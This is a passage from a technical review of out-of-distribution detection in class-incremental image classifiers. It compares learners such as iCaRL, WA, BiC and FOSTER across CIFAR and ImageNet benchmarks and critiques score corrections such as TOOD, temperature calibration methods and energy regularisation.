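The frozen term w_c · φ_old stays the same for each image, so an old logit can fall only if the new extractor subtracts from it. To stop the network from growing indefinitely, FOSTER compresses both extractors into one by distillation. The compressed network learns to match softmax probabilities, so the overall level of the logits can shift again. FOSTER should protect the scores better than replay alone, but compression may remove part of that advantage.

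CODA-Prompt keeps a large pretrained vision transformer frozen and trains a set of prompts, each paired with a key. For each image, it compares the frozen transformer's features with all the keys and uses the similarities to weight the prompts. A linear head, which gains outputs with every task, then classifies the image.

Freezing the transformer limits how far features can move but does not constrain the head. If the loss on new images covers all the outputs, it pushes the old logits down, and there are no stored images to push them back up. If the loss covers only the current task's outputs, the old rows of the head do not change, but training never compares old classes with new ones, so their logits can end up at different levels.

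### Five learners on CIFAR-10

ElAraby and colleagues trained five of these learners on CIFAR-10 in five tasks, using the same ResNet-32 and three seeds. The AUROCs are average incremental values.

| Learner | Average accuracy | AUROC, energy | AUROC, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 80.9% | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| WA | 80.2% | 78.1% | 74.2% |
| BiC | 77.5% | 67.2% | 68.3% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 72.7% | 61.2% | 69.0% |
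| LwF | 67.9% | 72.2% | 66.3% |

WA's result fits the prediction, but BiC's energy AUROC is only 1.3 points above iCaRL's, with standard deviations across seeds of 1.0 and 1.5 points, which doesn't fit. LwF comes second even though it stores no old images for training. Its old-class energies may have fallen, but if so, this hurt the ranking less than it did in iCaRL.

Dark Experience Replay ranks last of the five methods when energy is the detection score, although it is the only one that penalises changes in the level of stored logits. Using MSP instead raises its AUROC by 7.8 points. MSP ignores the overall level of the logits, so the differences between logits probably carried information that the level obscured. Bringing each task's energies to a common level recovered about as much AUROC as switching to MSP, which is consistent with this explanation.

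One possible explanation is that the network memorised the stored images. The penalty would then hold their logits in place while the logits of unseen images from the same classes drifted. Comparing the energies of stored and held-out images would test this.

The ranking of the learners also changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, again with three seeds, the energy score had an AUROC of 58.1% for iCaRL, 64.6% for Dark Experience Replay, 65.6% for BiC and 71.9% for WA. On ImageNet-1K split into 100 tasks, with a single seed, Dark Experience Replay and WA were nearly equal at 70.2% and 70.1%, while BiC had 59.2%.

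WA also lost its lead when ElAraby and colleagues replaced the ResNet with a pretrained vision transformer on CIFAR-100. Its energy AUROC was 60.9%, compared with 62.8% for Dark Experience Replay, 64.7% for LwF and 65.6% for BiC, again with one seed. WA classified about 86% of the newest task's images correctly but at most 30% of any older task's. Equal average row lengths evidently don't guarantee balanced outputs, since logits also depend on the rows' directions and the features.

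### Four learners and 15 detectors

Miao and colleagues tested iCaRL, BiC, WA and FOSTER with nine post-hoc detectors and six that train an additional head on frozen features. They added ten classes per step on CIFAR-100, as in the experiments above, and 100 per step on ImageNet-1K. For ImageNet-1K, they used a ResNet-18 and a buffer of 20,000 images. They averaged the results over three runs, all steps and six collections of unknown images.

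| Dataset and measure | iCaRL | BiC | WA | FOSTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 60.1% | 61.7% | 65.9% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-100, mean AUROC of 15 detectors | 70.1% | 69.0% | 72.6% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100, AUROC of energy | 70.4% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 75.8% |
| CIFAR-100, FPR@95 of energy | 83.7% | 82.0% | 81.2% | 77.2% |
| ImageNet-1K, mean AUROC of 15 detectors | 65.8% | 69.2% | 66.9% | 68.8% |
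| ImageNet-1K, AUROC of energy | 65.6% | 70.2% | 66.6% | 69.4% |
| ImageNet-1K, FPR@95 of energy | 91.9% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.5% |

FOSTER does well on both datasets, which fits the idea that its frozen old network protects the scores. WA and BiC both correct their new outputs, but WA beats BiC by 3.6 points on average on CIFAR-100, while BiC beats WA by 2.3 points on ImageNet-1K. We therefore can't predict much about how well a learner will detect unknown images just from knowing that it corrects its new outputs.

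The errors are large throughout. Energy scoring has an FPR@95 of 77% even with FOSTER on CIFAR-100, and around 90% with all four learners on ImageNet-1K.

Energy has a higher AUROC than MSP for all four learners on both datasets, by 0.6 to 4.1 points. On ImageNet-1K, however, it also has a higher FPR@95 for every learner except BiC (92.2% against 89.2% for WA, for example). Energy ranks known images above unknown ones slightly more often overall, but it is worse at separating unknown images from the lowest-scoring known images, which set the threshold.

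The choice of detector matters about as much as the choice of learner. With iCaRL on CIFAR-100, the 15 detectors' AUROCs range from 64.4% to 73.2%, while the four learners' averages differ by less than six points. Some detectors also work much better with one learner than another. Relation, which compares each input with training examples, has the lowest AUROC of the 15 with iCaRL (64.4%) and the highest with WA (76.1%).

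### Later classes as the unknown images

Gupta and colleagues tested the widest range of learners, but only on CIFAR-100. They paired 15 learners with 14 post-hoc detectors, for 210 combinations. They then retrained six of the learners with each of three training methods meant to improve detection, for another 252. The learners with a memory stored 2,000 images. The unknown images came from all later tasks.

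The AUROCs below are for MSP, before any of the special training methods. The accuracy column gives the average over the ten-task sequence.

| Learner | Accuracy, 10 tasks | AUROC, 5 tasks | AUROC, 10 tasks | AUROC, 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data so far | 76.3% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 74.4% |
| BiC | 62.0% | 68.0% | 64.7% | 62.7% |
| Expandable network | 59.6% | 63.9% | 58.3% | 54.0% |
| iCaRL | 57.7% | 67.7% | 62.8% | 56.1% |
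| ER-ACE | 57.2% | 68.1% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Plain replay | 54.4% | 67.2% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| LwF | 45.6% | 65.4% | 61.3% | 56.7% |

The network in the first row serves as a control because it trains on all the data seen so far at every step. Its AUROC hardly changes whether the 100 classes arrive in five, ten or 20 tasks, so the changing mix of known and unknown classes can't explain why iCaRL loses more than 11 points between five tasks and 20. With ten tasks, even the best of the other learners in the table is nine points below the control, although both have the same known and unknown classes.

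Learners without stored images fall further behind as the sequence gets longer. LwF is less than two points behind plain replay with five tasks and more than seven points behind with 20. This may partly explain why LwF does relatively well in ElAraby and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, which has only five tasks of two classes each. iCaRL also declines steeply despite its memory, so storing images doesn't prevent the decline by itself.

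ER-ACE is a variant of replay that computes the loss on new images over only the current classes, so those images no longer directly lower the logits of old classes. If that lowering hurts detection, ER-ACE should detect unknown images better than plain replay. It does in all three splits, but by at most 0.9 points, which is only weak evidence that the lowering matters.

The expandable network has the lowest AUROC in every split, even though it adds a feature extractor for every task and keeps the old ones, which should make its scores at least as stable as FOSTER's. Neither benchmark tested both networks, and Miao and colleagues' good results with FOSTER may depend on details of the method, such as its compression step, or on their use of outside image collections.

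Across all 15 learners, Gupta and colleagues found that simple scores from the head, including MSP, MaxLogit and energy, gave the most reliable results. The Mahalanobis detector was among the weakest. Outdated class averages may account for much of this, because the researchers added statistics for new classes after each task without recomputing those of the old ones. The detector worked best with iCaRL, where it did 12% better than on the network trained with all the data. The researchers suggest that learners built around class averages may suit detectors that measure distance.

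### CODA-Prompt with a linear head

Udayangani and colleagues tested CODA-Prompt on CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, and on ImageNet-R. The results below are for an ordinary linear head on the last test in each sequence, when only one task remained unknown.

| Dataset | Tasks | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB-200 | 5 | 73.9% | 79.3% | 66.2% |
| CUB-200 | 10 | 68.4% | 77.4% | 71.9% |
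| CUB-200 | 20 | 61.7% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 5 | 78.0% | 85.4% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 10 | 76.5% | 86.3% | 45.7% |
| ImageNet-R | 20 | 73.9% | 85.3% | 53.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 40 | 68.8% | 81.6% | 53.2% |

These AUROCs are higher than almost all of those for the small ResNets, but the prompts may not be the reason. The transformer is much larger and starts from pretrained features. If its pretraining included ImageNet, as is common for such models, it had already learned to recognise the objects in ImageNet-R, including those in the tasks treated as unknown.

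Going from five tasks to 20 on ImageNet-R barely changes the AUROC but raises the FPR@95 by nearly 11 points. We would expect this if a minority of known images fell to very low scores while the rest kept their rank. Those images probably come from old classes. The task-by-task comparison fits this explanation because it found more false positives for older tasks, but it used a KAN, a head built from bell-shaped functions, instead of the linear head.

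### Whether accuracy predicts detection

On CIFAR-100, more accurate learners tend to detect unknown images better in Miao and colleagues' benchmark. WA and FOSTER beat iCaRL and BiC on both accuracy and mean AUROC, and the two measures have a correlation of 0.87 across the four learners. With only four points, this correlation is weak evidence of a general relationship. BiC is more accurate than iCaRL with 10 or 20 classes per step, but its energy AUROC is lower in both settings.

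The pattern does not hold on ImageNet-1K. With 100 classes per step, WA is more accurate than BiC (52.2% versus 49.6%), but BiC detects unknown images better. With 50 classes per step, WA and FOSTER both have an accuracy of 46.0%, but with the energy score, WA's AUROC is about 62.5% and FOSTER's is about 67.5%.

Low accuracy alone does not convincingly explain why the pattern fails on ImageNet-1K, although Miao and colleagues suggest that it fails because all the learners classify poorly there. With 200 classes per step, WA reaches 58.4% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, which is higher than BiC's 55.9% on CIFAR-100 with five classes per step. WA is the most accurate of the four learners in that ImageNet-1K setting, but its energy AUROC is almost four points below BiC's.

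The other benchmarks show hardly any correlation. In the CIFAR-10 table above, the correlation between accuracy and energy AUROC is 0.14. LwF, for example, has the lowest accuracy of the five methods but the second-highest energy AUROC. ElAraby and colleagues instead cite BiC, which they say detects better than Dark Experience Replay despite lower accuracy, but in their results BiC has the higher accuracy, 77.5% against 72.7%.

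For the six incremental learners in Gupta and colleagues' ten-task results, the correlation between accuracy and MSP's AUROC is 0.13. Leaving out the expandable network raises it to 0.71. Because one learner can change the result this much, these correlations are all weak evidence of how well accuracy predicts AUROC for learners outside the benchmark.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learner is necessary but not sufficient for good detection. "Necessary" is too strong for comparisons between learners, because LwF's AUROC was three points higher than the expandable network's even though its average accuracy was 14 points lower. But the network with access to all earlier data did far better than every incremental learner on both measures, so a learner that forgot much less would probably detect better too.

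Changing only the final classifier can also raise accuracy while making out-of-distribution detection worse. On CUB-200 with 20 tasks, Udayangani and colleagues replaced CODA-Prompt's linear head with a rule that picks the nearest class average. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 81.4%, but FPR@95 worsened from 67.9% to 76.4%. A classifier can choose the right known class by comparing the classes with one another, but rejecting an unknown image depends on how well even the best class fits.

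Accuracy and AUROC also decline at different rates as a single learner adds tasks. Miao and colleagues found that iCaRL's AUROC fell quickly over the first few steps and then levelled off, while its accuracy kept falling. They argue that remembering a forgotten class is harder than telling it apart from unknown images. The scales also differ, because a detector that can't tell a task's images from unknown ones still has an AUROC of 50% on that task, whereas accuracy on a forgotten task can drop to zero.

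ElAraby and colleagues found a weak correlation between feature drift and OOD forgetting (r = 0.365, against 0.880 for accuracy forgetting), using roughly 11 data points. They describe each point as a separate learner but name only five. If the rest are variants of those five, the data contain even less independent information than 11 separate learners would.

Those two correlations also don't determine how closely accuracy forgetting and OOD forgetting are related. If both were measured on the same learners, the correlation between them must lie between −0.12 and 0.76. At the top of that range, a learner's loss of accuracy would predict its loss of OOD detection fairly well. Correlating the two directly would give the actual value.

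### Why the benchmarks disagree

The Energy score with iCaRL on CIFAR-100 has an AUROC of 70.4% in Miao and colleagues' benchmark but 58.1% in ElAraby and colleagues', although both used a ResNet-32, ten tasks of ten classes, three runs and the same kinds of unknown images. The two benchmarks' results are much closer for the other two continual-learning methods they share.

| Learner | Accuracy, Miao and colleagues | Accuracy, ElAraby and colleagues | Energy AUROC, Miao and colleagues | Energy AUROC, ElAraby and colleagues |
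|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 60.1% | 53.0% | 70.4% | 58.1% |
| BiC | 61.7% | 62.3% | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| WA | 65.9% | 63.8% | 73.0% | 71.9% |

The difference in averaging methods doesn't explain the gap. Miao and colleagues weight all six collections equally, so the two near collections make up a third of the result. ElAraby and colleagues average the near and far results, which gives the near collections half the weight. Applying ElAraby and colleagues' method to Miao and colleagues' benchmark changes its iCaRL figure only from 70.4% to 70.7%.

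Memory size could explain some of the difference. Miao and colleagues store 2,000 images. ElAraby and colleagues describe a buffer of 700 images for calibrating scores on CIFAR-100 but don't give a separate size for training. If iCaRL also trained with 700, it would have about eight images per old class while learning the tenth task, instead of 22, and the prior shift against old classes would grow from 3.1 to 4.2 in logits. But BiC and WA also depend on replay, so a much smaller memory should have hurt them too, and BiC's accuracy is slightly higher in ElAraby and colleagues' benchmark than in Miao and colleagues'.

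A difference specific to iCaRL is therefore more likely, plausibly in how it was trained. ElAraby and colleagues describe one schedule for all models, with a learning rate that starts at 0.1, although they also say they used each method's recommended settings. Gupta and colleagues, who used the same Avalanche library, raised iCaRL's learning rate to 2.0 to make training converge reliably and reached 57.7% accuracy. A rate of 0.1 could have left iCaRL undertrained, with lower accuracy and smaller logits.

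The implementations may also use different losses. If one of them replaced iCaRL's original sigmoids with a softmax, the scale of its logits, and therefore of its energies, could differ. That could help explain why energy beats MSP by 2.6 points for iCaRL in Miao and colleagues' benchmark but trails it by 3.4 points in ElAraby and colleagues'. Training iCaRL in both codebases with the same loss, memory and learning rate would show how much of the 12-point gap comes from these settings.

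## Correcting the scores after training

A post-hoc correction changes how a confidence score is calculated from a trained network's outputs, without changing the network. Applying it after each task takes little compute. But it can help only if the outputs still separate images of known classes from images of unknown ones and the score obscures that difference.

### What a single offset or temperature can change

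Adding the same number to every energy, or dividing them all by the same positive number, preserves their ranking, so AUROC and FPR@95 stay the same. To raise AUROC, a correction has to shift the energies of known and unknown images by different amounts, so that some of them change order.

Dividing the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before computing the score doesn't change the MaxLogit ranking but can change the MSP ranking. For example, an image with one logit of 4 and nine of 0 has an MSP of 0.86, and an image with logits of 5 and 4 and eight of 0 has an MSP of 0.70. With T = 3, the values are 0.30 and 0.31, so the order flips. The flip raises AUROC if only the second image is from a known class and lowers it if only the first is.

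ODIN uses an extreme temperature, T = 1,000, at which the softmax probability ranks images by how far their largest logit exceeds their average logit. But a single temperature scales the logits of old and new classes equally, so it can't correct a bias that affects only one group.

### Dividing by weight length and entropy

He and Zhu proposed a correction in 2022 that distinguishes between classes and between tasks. It first divides each logit by the length of that class's weight row:

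z′_c = z_c / ‖w_c‖

WA rescales all the new rows by one shared factor, whereas this step gives every class its own. The second step applies softmax to the corrected logits, finds the class with the largest probability, and looks at the M classes of the task it belongs to. It divides the MSP by the entropy H of those M probabilities:

H = −Σ p_c log_M p_c, summed over the classes of that task

Score = MSP / (H + 0.00001)

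The published formula for H lacks the minus sign. This is presumably a misprint, because the formula as printed would give the lowest scores to the images classified with the most confidence.

The entropy lowers the score more when an image resembles two classes from the same task than when it resembles classes from different tasks. Suppose there are two tasks with two classes each, and two images both have an MSP of 0.60. The first image has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.05 in its top task, which gives an entropy of 0.66 and a score of 0.91. The second has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, which gives an entropy of 0.97 and a score of 0.62. He and Zhu chose this design because continual learners usually remain good at telling apart the classes within a task.

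These are average AUROCs on CIFAR-100 over five runs, with the next task's classes as the unknown images:

| Score | 5 classes per task | 10 classes per task | 20 classes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.9% | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| ODIN | 72.3% | 71.5% | 71.5% |
| Weight-length step only | 70.8% | 71.3% | 69.9% |
| Entropy step only | 71.2% | 71.9% | 70.6% |
| Both steps | 75.4% | 73.6% | 72.9% |

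Both steps together beat MSP by 4.8 to 7.5 points and ODIN by 1.4 to 3.1 points. The gain is largest with five classes per task, where the sequence is longest. He and Zhu expected this, since more training steps let more bias build up. They don't report the spread across runs, which matters most for the small margins over ODIN. Even with both steps, FPR@95 is between 79% and 82%.

Their comparison with the energy score is less informative because they also computed energy with T = 1,000. At that temperature, the energy is almost exactly a constant plus the average logit, so it differs from the usual energy score.

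The networks also learned without human labels. He and Zhu grouped each new task's images into clusters and trained the network as if these were classes, so the results may not carry over to ordinary supervised learning. They repeated the test with a second learner, LUCIR, and obtained AUROCs of 76.2%, 74.2% and 73.4%. But they give no uncorrected scores for LUCIR, so we can't tell how much the correction contributed.

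### Recentring the energy of each task

TOOD, short for Task-Aware OOD Score Calibration, is the correction that ElAraby and colleagues propose for the old-new score gap. It splits the logits according to the task that introduced each class and computes a separate energy for each task t:

E_t(x) = log Σ exp(z_c(x)), summed over the classes of task t

The split alone changes little. With n tasks, the ordinary energy is never more than log n above the largest of the task energies, which is 1.6 for five tasks. The important step is to bring the tasks to a common level. After each task, TOOD passes a small set of known images through the network and records the mean energy μ_t that each task's images get from their own task's outputs. The mean-shift version then moves every task to the level of a reference task, by default the newest:

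E′_t(x) = E_t(x) + μ_ref − μ_t

A second version, called robust anchor, also corrects for differences in spread. It uses the median m_t and the median absolute deviation s_t, which is the typical distance of the energies from their median:

E′_t(x) = m_ref + (s_ref / s_t) · (E_t(x) − m_t)

Suppose an old task has a median of 6 and a deviation of 2, and the newest task has a median of 14 and a deviation of 4. Old-task energies of 8 and 4 then become 18 and 10, which doubles the difference between them. Outliers affect medians less than means. But a deviation estimated from a few stored images can be too small, and dividing by it exaggerates unimportant differences.

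The final score is the largest corrected energy:

S(x) = max_t E′_t(x)

ElAraby and colleagues also describe an optional margin term, equal to λ times the gap between the two largest corrected energies. They reason that a known image should fit one task much better than the rest. They use λ = 0.5 in all their main experiments.

### Two tasks and three images

Suppose the mean energy is 6 for the first task and 14 for the second, so the mean shift adds 8 to every first-task energy. The table shows this correction for one known image from each task and one unknown image.

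| Image | Task energies | Ordinary energy | Corrected task energies | Largest | With margin term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, first task | 7 and 3 | 7.0 | 15 and 3 | 15 | 21 |
| Known, second task | −3 and 12 | 12.0 | 5 and 12 | 12 | 15.5 |
| Unknown | 5 and 10 | 10.0 | 13 and 10 | 13 | 14.5 |

With ordinary energy, the unknown image scores above the known image from the first task. Recentring puts this pair in the right order, but it also raises the unknown image's score from 10 to 13, above that of the known image from the second task. One of the two known-unknown pairs is now wrong instead of the other, so the AUROC stays at 50%. The margin term corrects the remaining error because the unknown image fits both tasks about equally well.

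The margin term can also cause errors. If one task contains buses and another contains lorries, a photograph of a bus may get high energies from both, and the small margin would then make it look more out-of-distribution.

Recentring adds 8 to the first-task energy of every image, although ElAraby and colleagues argue that it raises the scores of known images selectively because an unknown image activates no task strongly. An image's score is its largest task energy. If the first-task energy was already the largest, the score rises by the full 8. If the second-task energy was larger, the score rises by less, or not at all. Recentring therefore works best when unknown images get their high scores from new classes, which fits the pattern Miao and colleagues found, and works badly when unknown images resemble old classes.

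### Why the method needs no task label

TOOD needs a record of which outputs belong to which task. This is already available in class-incremental learning, because the learner adds outputs in groups, one for each task. TOOD doesn't need the task label of a test image, since it computes every task's energy and takes the largest.

ElAraby and colleagues tested how much the grouping matters by splitting each task's classes into smaller groups, three per task on CIFAR-100 and two on CIFAR-10. AUROC fell by only 0.5 points on average across five learners, both datasets and three seeds. But each smaller group still contained classes from a single task, whose logits had presumably drifted together. Groups that mix old and new classes would be a harder test.

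The task with the largest corrected energy isn't always the right one. *When Neural Collapse Fails to Route* (2026) tests similar offsets, one per task, fitted on replay images to improve classification. In one setting, the network chose the right class for 97% of test images when it was given their task, but when it wasn't, it still placed 40% of them in the wrong task. These mistakes matter less for detection, because a known image passes the threshold if its score for any task is high enough.

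The choice of reference task doesn't affect AUROC, because it shifts or scales all the corrected energies together, but it does affect the threshold. If the newest task is the reference, the level of the corrected scores can change at every step. Mapping every task to a fixed median and spread would keep the scores of known images at about the same level across steps, so an old threshold might still accept the right share of them. The scores of unknown images could still drift, and ElAraby and colleagues don't test a threshold chosen at an earlier step.

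### Gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

These are average incremental AUROCs for CIFAR-10 in five tasks, with standard deviations over three seeds:

| Learner | MSP | Energy | Energy, mean shift | Energy, robust anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Experience Replay | 69.0 ± 0.6% | 61.2 ± 0.7% | 69.3 ± 0.9% | 68.6 ± 0.9% |
| BiC | 68.3 ± 0.6% | 67.2 ± 1.0% | 71.6 ± 0.2% | 70.6 ± 0.3% |
| LwF | 66.3 ± 0.6% | 72.2 ± 0.5% | 73.2 ± 0.3% | 73.0 ± 0.7% |
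| iCaRL | 63.0 ± 1.4% | 65.9 ± 1.5% | 66.5 ± 1.5% | 66.4 ± 1.4% |
| WA | 74.2 ± 2.1% | 78.1 ± 2.3% | 78.3 ± 2.1% | 78.2 ± 2.4% |

The mean shift adds 8.1 points for Dark Experience Replay and 4.4 for BiC, well beyond the variation between seeds. The gains for iCaRL and WA are smaller than that variation. They could still be real, because the scores with and without the shift come from the same trained networks and may rise and fall together from seed to seed. The spread of the per-seed differences would show whether they are, but ElAraby and colleagues report only the spread of each score.

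For Dark Experience Replay, however, switching to plain MSP gains almost as much as the correction, although the correction has a lower FPR@95 (68.3% against 71.1%). Across the five learners, the mean shift improves on energy by an average of 2.9 points, but on the better of MSP and energy by only 1.1. Still, an operator would need a sample of unknown images to tell in advance which of the two will work better, and corrected energy is at least as good as both for every learner in the table.

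That advantage doesn't extend to CIFAR-100. The robust anchor raises BiC from 65.6% to 68.8%, but it raises iCaRL only from 58.1% to 58.9%, still below the 61.5% iCaRL gets with MSP. The mean shift lowers WA from 71.9% to 71.7%. ElAraby and colleagues report that at least one version of TOOD ranks first or second among the detectors in eight of the ten combinations of dataset and learner. They attribute the two exceptions to small score gaps, but one of these is iCaRL on CIFAR-100, and elsewhere they count iCaRL among the learners with a large gap.

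### The first task and the average

ElAraby and colleagues' plot shows that TOOD recovers most of the 35 points of AUROC that iCaRL lost on the first CIFAR-10 task. But TOOD raises iCaRL's average over all tasks and steps by only about half a point.

Part of the reason is that the average includes many results with little to repair. With five tasks, the first task's result at the last step is one twenty-fifth of the average. Even so, recovering more than half of 35 points there should add at least 0.7 points, and the first task presumably gained at some earlier steps too. If the plot and the average describe the same networks, the correction must have lowered AUROC for some other tasks or steps. This can happen because recentring an old task can raise the scores of unknown images above those of known images from the newest task, as in the example with three images. Publishing the AUROC of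 every task at every step, before and after correction, would show where the losses are.

### Which part of the correction helps

ElAraby and colleagues tested whether treating the tasks separately is enough. They divided each task's energy by its standard deviation, without recentring, and took the largest result. This lowered AUROC by an average of 3.6 points compared with ordinary energy across both CIFAR datasets and all five learners, while TOOD raised it by 3.1. They conclude that TOOD's improvement comes from the recentring.

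Dividing without recentring also introduces its own error, which makes it a weak control. Suppose an old task's energies have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, and a new task's have a mean of 18 and a standard deviation of 4. After the division, the means are 6 and 4.5, so the old task scores higher than the new one only because its energies vary less. The comparison between the two versions of TOOD is better evidence for recentring. On CIFAR-10, the mean shift, which doesn't adjust the spread, does slightly better than the robust anchor for all five learners.

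On CIFAR-10, raising the margin term's λ from 0 to 0.5 added 2.4 points for Dark Experience Replay and 0.9 for iCaRL, but lowered BiC's score by 1.1. iCaRL's total gain is only about half a point, so recentring alone probably leaves its average unchanged or slightly lower. For Dark Experience Replay, recentring still accounts for most of the gain.

MSP also depends on how far the top-scoring class leads the others, so the margin term may restore some information that energy discards. Adding a similar margin to ordinary energy, without recentring, would isolate the margin's contribution.

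### ImageNet-1K and vision transformers

ElAraby and colleagues ran TOOD on two larger tests, each with a single seed. The first split ImageNet-1K into 100 tasks of ten classes.

| Learner | AUROC, energy | AUROC, mean shift | FPR@95, energy | FPR@95, mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiC | 59.2% | 65.2% | 86.1% | 76.5% |
| Dark Experience Replay | 70.2% | 71.4% | 76.9% | 76.2% |
| WA | 70.1% | 65.7% | 76.4% | 77.4% |

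BiC improves substantially on both measures. WA loses 4.4 points of AUROC, as much as BiC gains on CIFAR-10. ElAraby and colleagues call the loss marginal but present the gain as evidence for the method.

The number of tasks may have contributed to WA's loss. Before recentring, an old task with low energies rarely determines an unknown image's score. Recentring brings all 100 tasks to the same level, so any of them can give the image a high score. If each task independently had a 3% chance of lifting the score above the threshold, the overall chance would be 14% with five tasks and 95% with 100. Real task energies aren't independent, so the increase should be smaller, and BiC's gain shows that the benefit of correcting a large score gap can outweigh it.

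The second test used a pretrained vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, the robust anchor raised WA from 60.9% to 68.3% and BiC from 65.6% to 66.6%. Dark Experience Replay fell by 0.1 points and LwF by 0.8. WA and Dark Experience Replay were both far more accurate on the newest task than on older ones, yet only WA benefited. ElAraby and colleagues infer that the benefit depends on the gap in the scores rather than the imbalance in accuracy, but they don't report the gap's size for these networks.

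The effect on WA therefore ranges from a loss of 4.4 points to a gain of 7.4, and knowing which learner trained a network isn't enough to decide whether to apply the correction. The differences between the stored means μ_t might be a better guide, because an operator can measure them without any unknown images. Plotting them against the change in AUROC for all the trained networks would show whether they predict when TOOD helps.

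### Statistics from images the network has trained on

TOOD needs few stored images. On CIFAR-10, its results were unstable with fewer than 20 in total and levelled off between 50 and 100, or 10 to 20 per task at the end of the sequence. The main CIFAR-10 experiments use 200.

Where those images come from may matter more. For learners with a replay buffer, ElAraby and colleagues take the statistics from the buffer, so the network has already trained on the images. Hwang, Kim and Whang (2025) found in *T-CIL* that networks trained with replay on CIFAR-100 classified their stored images almost perfectly, even for old tasks on which their test accuracy was low. The energies of stored images may likewise be unrepresentative of those of test images.

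If stored images score 3 points too high in every task, the errors cancel in μ_ref − μ_t. But suppose an old task's stored images average 9 and its unseen images average 6, while both average 18 in the newest task. TOOD then raises the old task's scores by 9 instead of the required 12, leaving a quarter of the gap.

Keeping some images out of training would avoid this. *Continual Calibration* (2026) describes such a scheme for language models that learn a series of tasks. The scheme reserves 200 labelled examples per task (1,600 for eight tasks) and uses them to reset each task's threshold after every training step. A class-incremental learner couldn't use those thresholds directly, because they require knowing which task an input belongs to, but it could compute TOOD's statistics from examples reserved in this way. Reserving examples leaves less memory for replay, however. When Hwang and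 colleagues reserved a quarter of the memory for validation, average accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 56.25% to 53.56%.

### Calibrated probabilities are a different goal

Despite its name, TOOD doesn't calibrate probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that predictions with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of predictions. If 100 predictions have 90% confidence and 70 are correct, and another 100 have 60% confidence and 60 are correct, the gaps are 20 points and 0, and the ECE is 10%.

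Good calibration doesn't imply good OOD detection. If a classifier gives every image, known or unknown, a confidence of 60% and labels 60% of known images correctly, its ECE on known images is 0, but its MSP has an AUROC of 50%. A classifier that is calibrated on known images also becomes overconfident when unknown images are included. If half of the inputs that receive 80% confidence belong to no learned class, only 40% of the predictions at that confidence are correct.

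Temperature scaling is the standard way to calibrate a trained classifier. It chooses the temperature T that minimises the cross-entropy loss on held-out images, and it never changes the predicted class. In class-incremental learning, suitable held-out images are hard to find. Hwang and colleagues showed that a temperature fitted only on the newest task moves further from the best value as tasks accumulate, because the network is less accurate on old tasks. A temperature fitted on stored images is much too low, because the network classifies nearly all of them correctly.

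T-CIL makes the stored images harder to classify by adding small adversarial changes that push the network towards a wrong class. It pushes images from old tasks towards the nearest wrong class in feature space and images from the newest task towards the farthest. This makes the old images harder to classify than the new ones, as is also the case for unseen images. T-CIL sets the size of the changes using held-out images from the newest task.

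Serra and Buettner (2025), in *DATS*, found that the best temperature varied between tasks, and that corrections with one shared temperature could make calibration substantially worse on some of them. Their method sets the temperature according to how far the test images' classes are from those of the newest task. It estimates one distance for a whole set of test images, so it suits inputs grouped by task better than a mixed stream.

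*MT-CC* (Yun, Choi and Han, 2026) instead sorts individual images into two groups, each with its own temperature. A small network assigns each image to a group using the class probabilities, the total probability of the old classes and that of the new classes, and the gap between the two largest logits. The table gives ECE for a replay learner on CIFAR-100, averaged over ten tasks and five seeds.

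| Correction | Images used to fit it | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 27.6% |
| One temperature | Newest task | 16.1% |
| Two temperatures | Newest task | 16.0% |
| One temperature (T-CIL) | Altered stored images and newest task | 6.0% |
| Two temperatures (MT-CC) | Altered stored images and newest task | 4.5% |

Most of the improvement comes from the altered stored images, which reduce the error by ten points, although Yun and colleagues credit the two temperatures. The second temperature reduces the error by another 1.5 points when those images are used, and by almost nothing without them.

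Giving each image the temperature of its true task, which a real system couldn't do, left an ECE of 5.9%. MT-CC's two groups therefore worked better than the actual tasks, perhaps because overconfidence also varies within a task. Yun and colleagues found that overconfidence grew with the gap between the two largest logits after incremental training, but not after joint training on all classes. A large gap is therefore a less reliable sign of a correct prediction in an incremental learner. These experiments don't test whether it is also a less reliable sign of a known image. TOOD's margin term relies on a similar sign, a large gap between task energies.

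Other methods, such as *SAMix* (2025) and *IDER* (2026), improve calibration during training. Post-hoc methods that use different temperatures for different images can reorder the images' MSPs, so improving calibration on known classes could make OOD detection better or worse. A natural next test is to measure AUROC on unknown images before and after post-hoc correction.

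## Changing the training or the classifier head

Post-hoc corrections can only adjust a trained classifier's outputs. Researchers have also tried to improve the outputs themselves, either by retraining with a loss that depends on how high the outputs are or by redesigning the classifier head.

### An extra classifier trained for detection

Cross-entropy does not constrain the overall level of the logits, so the energies for old classes can fall without penalty. Bi-directional Energy Regularization (BER), which Miao and colleagues propose alongside their benchmark, penalizes the energy directly.

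After each task, BER freezes the feature extractor and trains an extra classifier on top of it for ten epochs, using the new images and the replay buffer. The original classifier is unchanged and still chooses the label, so accuracy stays the same, while the extra classifier supplies the energy score. The next task starts from the original classifier, so the extra training can't cause additional forgetting.

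The extra classifier needs examples of unknown images, which the learner doesn't have. BER makes substitutes by blending two images, x_i and x_j, from different new classes:

x̄ = β x_i + (1 − β) x_j

It also blends a new image x with a stored image m from an old class, and treats the result as a known image:

m̄ = λ x + (1 − λ) m

With energy signed so that higher means more likely known, the losses are:

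L_new = mean of max(0, a − E(x))² + mean of max(0, E(x̄) − b)²

L_old = mean of max(0, a − E(m̄))²

L = cross-entropy + 0.1 (L_new + L_old)

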